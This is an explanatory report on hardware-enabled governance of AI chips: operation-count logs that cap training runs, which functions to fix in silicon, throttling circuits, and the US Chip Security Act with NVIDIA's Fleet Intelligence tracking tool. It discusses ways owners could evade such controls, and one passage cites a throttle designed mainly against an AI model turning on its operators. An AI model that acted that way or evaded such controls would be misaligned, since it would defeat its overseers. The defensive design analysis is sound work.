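A cap on a training run shows how the fixed and changeable parts can work together. Thousands of chips contribute to the total, and they pass results back and forth, so simply adding up their reports can count the same work twice. Petrie and Aarne propose the following method:

1. The operator switches each AI chip off for long enough to clear its memory.
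2. When the chip restarts, its interlock chooses a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. The interlock raises the count as its chip performs operations.
4. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and the count for each.
5. The receiving interlock copies any new sessions into its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

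The sum of the counts in a log is the largest number of operations that could have contributed to the data on that chip. In this example, chips A and B work on the same task:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
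| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

After B returns its result, A's total is 3,000. If the chips had exchanged only totals, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reached 5,000.

A gate in the interlock stops the chip when the total reaches the current limit. With a limit of 4,000, both chips in the example can continue. If the signers lower the limit to 3,200, A has to stop at once, because its total is 3,500, while B can perform another 200 operations. The counter, the rule for merging logs and the gate are the same in both cases, so a designer could build them into circuits and make only the limit updatable.

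The log is small enough for this. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session number and 12 for the count, so a million chips would need 28 megabytes. Twelve bytes can hold a count of up to 8 × 10^28, which an H100 would take about 2.5 million years to reach. This would avoid the problem with Clipper, whose designers fixed a field that was too short.

Data from outside the system is harder to handle because a developer could train a model up to the limit, export it, and bring it back disguised as training data with an operation count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor inspect and sign for outside data, or that the chips accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, they estimate that reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months. But ten runs need only nine waits, so the minimum is 27 months plus computing time, which is still a serious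 obstacle. The length of the delay and the list of trusted auditors belong with the updatable rules.

Another loophole arises if a chip keeps computing while it sends a long stream of data, because the log at the front of the stream becomes out of date. The interlock can add an allowance for this extra work in advance and halt the stream if the chip exceeds it.

### Which functions to fix

The same reasoning applies to the other functions of a governance feature.

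| Function | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Update verifier | Fixed | Anyone who could replace it could install any rules |
| Version counter | Fixed, and able only to rise | Otherwise owners could return to old rules |
| Clock | Fixed | An owner who slowed it could stretch a licence |
| Operation counter and gate | Fixed | Every limit depends on them |
| Throttle | Fixed circuits with adjustable strength | Software on the chip must not be able to bypass it |
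| Thresholds | Changeable | The right numbers drift as algorithms improve |
| Workload classifiers | Changeable | Training methods change and evaders adapt |
| List of approvers | Changeable, with a stricter vote | Signers lose keys, and agreements gain and lose members |

The update verifier depends on the list of approvers, but the parties must be able to remove a stolen key from it. The fixed verifier could keep the list in protected memory and replace it only when enough current approvers sign the new one, which Davidad described as a "quorum to change the quorum".

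However a designer divides the functions, at least part of the mechanism that checks updates must be fixed. If an update could replace the whole mechanism, other code would have to approve the replacement, and the same problem would apply to that code. AMD's processors, for example, still start with the faulty signature check because it is fixed.

### New rules every ten minutes

Davidad proposed that chips be able to receive broadcasts of new rules, perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI catastrophe as it happened. Isolated data centres could receive the broadcasts through a data diode.

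At that pace, a chip would receive 144 rulesets a day. If each one advanced a version counter made of fuses, the 64 steps that Caliptra requires would run out in less than 11 hours. The chip could instead use fuses only for firmware versions, and each ruleset could carry a signed time of issue. The chip would then reject any ruleset older than the one it had, so the fixed core would need the clock and a small protected memory.

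Ten minutes would be too short for signers to review a new program, but they could choose between rulesets they had already tested or change a number within an agreed range.

Speed also depends on when the old rules expire, since an unwilling owner can block the broadcasts until then. If rulesets lasted just ten minutes, each chip would need about 52,560 renewals a year. Even if only one renewal in 100,000 failed, the chance of at least one interruption in a year would be

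1 − 0.99999^52,560 ≈ 41%

If each ruleset lasted a day, brief broadcast failures would do no harm, but an unwilling owner could ignore an emergency rule for up to a day. Shortening the lifetime during a crisis would help only on chips that had already received a ruleset with the shorter lifetime.

### Why the core has to be small

Nobody can repair the fixed core, so it needs to be correct when the chip leaves the factory. Suppose, as an illustration, that careful programmers leave 0.1 undiscovered faults per 1,000 lines of code and that faults occur independently. A program of 50,000 lines then has five faults on average, and the chance that it has none is

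*e*^−5 ≈ 0.7%

A program of 2,000 lines has 0.2 faults on average, and its chance is

*e*^−0.2 ≈ 82%

Better programming alone would not make up the difference. Even with a tenth as many faults per line, the longer program would have only a 61% chance of having none.

Short programs are also easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that the code meets its specification. According to Davidad, HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, showed between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. He named seL4, a small operating-system kernel, as a foundation to build on, but said that adding and verifying NVIDIA's drivers would take a lot of work, some of which AI might do. Petrie and Aarne say that NVIDIA has verified the security logic on its GPUs' small processors, citing a paper about the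 company's adoption of SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs.

These examples make a verified core realistic, but a proof about software does not cover the hardware that runs it. Davidad was less sure that engineers could protect hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. Aarne and Petrie also consider physical defences much harder to verify than firmware or a chip's logic, and suggest that rival states design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another. A proof also cannot correct a bad specification, as Clipper's checksum showed. Workload classifiers may not even have a precise specification, because nobody can yet define "dangerous training" in terms a program can check, which is another reason to keep them out of the core.

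### Promises that later updates cannot break

Owners may fear that the signers will use updates to impose ever harsher rules. Designers have proposed several permanent limits on the signers' power, and each one adds to the fixed core.

One such limit is the baseline ruleset, which stays in force after a chip's licence or current rules expire. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous, if its connection to the outside is slow. Authorities could also sign particular workloads as permanently safe, such as running a certain model with certain safeguards. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. If the baseline allowed most uses other than AI research and development, a failed negotiation over new rules would do much less damage, and states might be more willing to accept majority voting.

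But a loophole in the baseline would be permanent too. Suppose the baseline allows clusters of 256 chips, and a fault in the bandwidth check lets several clusters exchange data at full speed. The signers could publish a correction, but chips would have to keep accepting the original baseline, as promised. Owners who wanted to exploit the fault would keep using the original. If the fault instead blocked work that the baseline should allow, owners would install the correction. Over time, corrections would therefore remove the mistakes that hurt owners but not the ones that help evaders.

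The baseline can also be wrong even if the code has no bugs. People may discover dangerous uses of a model years after an authority has permanently approved it, and a harmless cluster size may become dangerous as algorithms improve. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline weakens every later rule, while a very strict one is hardly better than none. They mention a simple baseline that always lets the chip run at reduced speed. This would be the easiest to get right, since the core would only have to set a throttle, not judge workloads.

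Davidad also wanted updates to be able to restrict future updates irreversibly. This is practical for some numerical limits. For example, the signers could promise never to set the limit on training runs below 10^24 operations, and the core could reject any ruleset with a lower number. But a later ruleset could meet that minimum and still make the chip useless by slowing it to 1% of normal speed. To rule out every such trick, designers would need a formal language for rules, with exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and permanent firmware to enforce them. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. They add that the people who set the rules might not choose to restrict themselves.

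A ratchet lets rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie discuss one that can only loosen, which protects owners from new demands. The easiest way to build it is to make all updates voluntary, since owners will install only the updates that benefit them. Such a ratchet would suit a system that first banned all large workloads, perhaps after a serious AI incident, and then added exceptions as people learned which ones were safe.

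It has the same weakness as the baseline. If the first version fails to block something it should, nobody can make owners install the repair. The signers also cannot add a new kind of control or withdraw an exception that turns out to be dangerous. A ratchet that only lets rules tighten would avoid these problems, but it would give owners no protection and make an overly strict rule permanent.

### Throttling by degrees

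A fixed core needs some way to act on its decisions, and stopping the whole chip is a crude one. The throttling circuits that Ma, Forzani and colleagues proposed in July 2026 would add four controls to a GPU's memory system:

- the share of the main cache (fast memory that all the cores use) that can accept new data;
- the delay before the cache handles a request;
- the rate at which the cache sends replies;
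- the number of simultaneous accesses to the small memory inside each core.

Together, the cache controls would add about 26,000 one-bit storage cells, and the control inside the cores would need none. Each control can change its setting in one clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle, about 80,000 cycles for the slowest control. The paper gives this as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1,410 MHz it is about 57 microseconds.

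The controls slowed language models much more than most other work. In simulations of six programs for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, the three cache controls slowed the programs much less than they slowed the AI workloads they targeted. The control inside the cores also slowed one of the scientific programs considerably. Switching off whole cores slowed nearly every workload.

The best control depends on how much data the chip processes at once. The added delay was most effective on small batches and the other three controls on large ones, with the crossover somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. If the choice of control were permanent, a developer could avoid much of the slowdown by changing the batch size. The circuits should therefore be fixed, but signed, updatable rules should determine which ones the chip uses and how strongly it applies them.

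Ma and colleagues focus mainly on an AI model that turns against its operators, and they assume that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the chip's circuits. The throttle would still need physical protection against an owner with a laboratory. The paper does not specify who triggers the throttle. It requires only that the chip cryptographically validate the command, which FlexHEG's update verifier could do.

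### Reprogrammable logic

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) lie between fixed circuits and firmware. An FPGA contains many small logic blocks, and a configuration file determines how they connect. Engineers can change the circuit after sale by loading a new file. For example, they could correct a faulty operation counter or add one for a new number format, as long as the original designers had wired the necessary signals to the FPGA.

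Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs for some or all of the guarantee logic, mainly because they are easier to trust. Outsiders can audit the configuration file, and the chip's regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot under a microscope. Engineers can also load different but equivalent configurations, so someone who plants a backdoor at the factory cannot predict what each block will do.

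An FPGA still depends on fixed circuits to check the signature on each configuration file. It is also larger and slower than fixed circuits that do the same job. FPGAs are therefore better suited to counters and checks that may need repair than to the update verifier or to encryption at full link speed.

### What developers have built

Engineers have tested parts of the design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof of concept then under construction, with open-source hardware and software and off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The developers intended it as a starting point and did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 a FlexHEG prototype was using detailed power measurements to monitor a chip. Ma and colleagues have run their throttle only in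 simulation.

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set a goal of demonstrating convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. It rated the components' technology readiness between 2 and 6 on a nine-point scale and set a target of at least 7 for all of them.

Petrie and Aarne later estimated that a version for leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. Their estimates for the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the record of operations and the automated checks add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. If the parts could easily be added to existing hardware, deployment might take two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait until chip designers built them into new models.

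## What a legal mandate should specify

Chip designers have little commercial reason to add a guarantee processor to their products, so a government that wants one will probably have to require it by law. The wording of the law will then influence which parts designers fix in silicon. Lawmakers can prescribe:

- a circuit, for example by ordering every AI chip to contain 1,000 of Petrie's security blocks with a named signature algorithm;
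- a function, for example by ordering every AI chip to stop after 30 days without a valid licence;
- a result, for example by ordering exporters to show that none of their chips have reached a prohibited country.

If a law prescribes a specific circuit, a company that finds a fault in the design can't sell a corrected chip until the government changes the rule. If Congress had named P-256 in such a law in 2025, manufacturers would now have to keep building it into new chips even though it has probably been weakened. Prescribing a circuit does, however, let inspectors compare a finished chip with a published design.

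A function can run in circuits or firmware, so the designer can hardwire the parts that need protection and keep the rest repairable. But a designer trying to save money could put the whole licence check in a driver that the owner can replace. To prevent this, the law could also set a security standard, such as a minimum cost per chip for disabling the feature on 10,000 chips.

If a mandate specifies a result rather than a chip feature, companies can use inspections and paperwork to comply. They can change their methods as smugglers adapt, but they have no reason to pay for stronger hardware while cheaper methods satisfy the regulator.

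The form of the mandate also determines how much of the work a factory could do.

| What the law prescribes | Foundry, which prints chips from a customer's design | Packaging plant, which encloses and often tests them |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit | Could reject designs without it, but could not add it to a customer's layout | Could add a separate security chip or a tamper-evident enclosure |
| A function | Could build the circuits beneath it, but not maintain the firmware | Could burn fuses, load the first firmware and test that an unlicensed chip stops |
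| A result | Could report how many chips it made | Could record serial numbers and the first destination |

A mandate that applies only to factories suits hardwired features best, because firmware that the designer releases after sale never passes through the foundry or the packaging plant.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, a bill against AI chip smuggling, mainly prescribes a result. In June 2026, its lead sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga, 2026). That version would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on data-centre AI chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

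The amendment defines the term as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". The original Senate bill ended the definition there. Huizenga's version adds examples: on-site audits, regular statements from trusted companies that they still have their chips, and location checks that use software or firmware. Commerce could also accept other methods. A company might therefore comply without changing its chips.

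Several provisions favour features that companies can add or change after manufacture:

- The first requirements must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which rules out circuits that designers have yet to develop.
- They apply to transfers within and between foreign countries as well as to exports, so they can cover older chips whose circuits nobody can change.
- Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and buyers, which is easier to do with firmware or fuses than with separate masks.
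- Companies get a reasonable time to repair a mechanism before they have to report that it failed.

The amendment also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This is weaker than an explicit ban, but it leaves little basis for requiring a licence check or a link limit. A compute meter would not hinder the chip, but it only counts operations and does not show where the chip is.

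A company that only fabricates chips for others would not have to provide the mechanism. It might still have to give the Commerce Department information for a register of chips. The exemption does not mention packaging plants.

If the Act became law in late December 2026, its deadlines would fall as follows:

| Time after enactment | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | July 2027 |
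| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Final rule and first requirements | December 2027 |
| Two years, then annually for three more | Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | December 2028 to December 2031 |
| Two years after an assessment | Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | December 2030 after the first assessment |

Rehman, a blogger without legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that these limits are too long. The May 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the first requirements and required Commerce to impose any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate, whereas later versions say it "may" do so. Rehman also points out that the "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them.

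Another change in Huizenga's June version weakens the mandate more directly. The final rule "may" require companies to tell the government when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, whereas the March 2026 committee version that Rehman quotes made this requirement mandatory. Without it, the government might never learn that a chip had failed a location check, even if the check worked perfectly.

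The required assessments of stronger mechanisms are better designed. Commerce would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, its effect on performance, and the risk that it introduces new vulnerabilities. Regulators could use these estimates to choose between firmware and hardware, instead of assuming that hardware is always safer.

### Its progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

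On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders had already agreed to include three bills. One is the Chip Security Act, and another is the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The final text of the defence bill had not been released as of 4 December, so the Chip Security Act was close to passage but its wording could still change.

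Representative Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-lead, had planned stricter legislation in 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a proposal for on-chip location verification and a boot restriction that would prevent unauthorised chips from starting. This proposal would prescribe a function, which either of Petrie's designs could perform. The Chip Security Act includes location verification, but its language on kill switches leaves out the boot restriction, which would probably need a separate law.

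### Objections and replies

In August 2025, NVIDIA published an argument against kill switches, which it described as built-in controls that can disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent". According to TweakTown's summary, NVIDIA argued that software features under the user's control are better than permanent hardware flaws.

There are two objections to a hardwired licence check. The first is that nobody can repair a flaw in silicon, which the record of boot ROM errors supports. Building the check in firmware would largely solve this problem. The second is that someone other than the owner could stop the chip, which would also be true of a check in firmware. A law could deal with secrecy by making sellers disclose the off-switch before purchase, but someone else could still use it to stop the owner's chip.

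NVIDIA was also trying to reassure Chinese customers. *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that after the US eased its restrictions on the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had hidden access points. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) describes the company's post as a response to that summons. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

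Foreign buyers may distrust both hardwired and firmware-based features. A later update could make firmware that now only reports location disable the chip, and buyers who cannot inspect the silicon have to trust the manufacturer about what is in it. A law could reduce the worry about updates by requiring public notice of every change to a governance feature, with a hash that owners could use to check the new firmware.

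The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster replied that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The association's objection would be much stronger against a requirement to add a new circuit than against this bill, which allows audits in place of any technical feature. The bill would also let Commerce, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, waive its requirements if they put US companies at an undue disadvantage.

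The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* uses the Clipper chip as a warning and says its flaw allowed unauthorised access through the government's backdoor. Blaze's attack instead let users keep the government out. Clipper is therefore better evidence that a hardwired rule can fail to bind its users than that it exposes them to outsiders. The Center's other objection, that location checks are unreliable, is more relevant to the current bill.

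Supporters mostly argue that enforcement is needed. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill because it would make export controls more effective and advanced chips harder for China to obtain. That is a reason to want stronger export controls, but it does not show whether software can enforce them when chip owners help the smugglers.

### What NVIDIA adopted

NVIDIA introduced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, at first as an optional service that customers installed themselves. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reported the company's assurance that the tool contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

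On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the US, but gave no starting date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, relays Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance programme was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA announced the programme the day before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress about chips reaching China.

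Fleet Intelligence is mostly software, but its evidence of a GPU's identity depends on hardware. Its parts, based on a technical description that NVIDIA published in May 2026, are:

| Part | Type | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that collects data on the server | Open-source software | The server's operator |
| Service that receives the data and judges the reports | Software on NVIDIA's computers | NVIDIA |
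| GPU firmware that the service checks | Firmware | NVIDIA releases it; the operator installs it |
| Key and root of trust that support the signed measurements | Hardware | Nobody, after manufacture |

The agent is read-only, so it cannot stop or slow a chip. The integrity check runs daily or on demand and covers the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not Hopper, which includes the H20. Hopper chips can sign measurements for other NVIDIA services, so the lack of coverage seems to be due to Fleet Intelligence rather than the chips' hardware.

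The tool estimates location from the communication delay between a GPU and NVIDIA's servers, with accuracy similar to looking up an internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. A more secure version could use the fact that no signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond. If a server sends a chip a nonce and receives a signed reply after *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance is at most

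300 × *t* / 2 = 150*t* km

Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive before this minimum time.

The chip has to sign the reply with a key that never leaves it, because otherwise another computer near the server could reply in its place. Signing also has to be fast unless the server can safely subtract the signing time. If a chip in Singapore took 20 milliseconds to sign, the check could establish only that the chip was within about 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen. A firmware update could add such a check to an existing chip with a protected key, which is why the Act can mandate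 location checks without requiring new hardware.

Fleet Intelligence cannot force a smuggled chip to report, because whoever has the chip can simply not install the agent. But inspectors can look for missing reports. If a neocloud bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,700 reported, inspectors could ask to see the other 300, though some might be broken or in storage. This check requires a complete record of sales and someone willing to follow up.

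Coverage is also small so far, at just over 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were worth five H100s, they would be only about 3% of the more than 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the start of 2026. The requirement should increase that share, and customers have a reason to cooperate. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a supplier with a Malaysian hub who would readily adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval to buy GPUs. New US rules require licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries.

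### Firmware first, stronger hardware later

CNAS's staged plan is the main compromise between using firmware within months and spending years on hardware that is harder to defeat. Using the firmware first would also show which rules work before anyone finalizes the circuits that support them.

The Chip Security Act follows a similar sequence, starting with available techniques and possibly adding "enhanced" mechanisms later. However, its limits on hardware changes and kill switches also apply to the later stage. Commerce could study tamper protection, but the Act would not direct it to require new circuits for location checks or a hardwired licence check, the kind of enforcement CNAS had in mind.

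One objection to starting with firmware is that governments may never reach the second, hardware stage. Companies that had paid for the weaker system could argue that it was sufficient, and officials could point to it as evidence of action. This is more likely if the second stage is optional, so lawmakers could set a date after which new chip designs must pass a published tamper-resistance test, and allow a delay only if independent testers found that the hardware was not ready.

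Rehman's complaint about speed is harder to meet, since the wording of a law cannot make a new chip generation arrive sooner. Commerce could require audits and firmware checks well before the one-year limit, but every chip sold before the new generation arrives would lack the new hardware. A law could at least require those chips to have rollback protection and a protected signing key, so that regulators could strengthen the firmware later.

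Foreign customers may object that a modest location check is the first step towards an off-switch. The staged plan gives them reason to think so, because its stated aim is stronger control. Legislators could require a new vote before any feature moved from reporting to enforcement. That would reassure some buyers but prevent regulators from responding quickly if reporting failed.

Early deployment can also create systems that later hardware cannot use. Petrie's second design, for example, made the licence files from his first obsolete. A mandate could avoid part of this problem by specifying what a licence or location report must prove and leaving its format to a technical standard that regulators can revise. The law would then need to name only the duties that should outlast any particular chip: who must repair a fault and how quickly, who must approve a change, and who must report a chip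 that fails its check.
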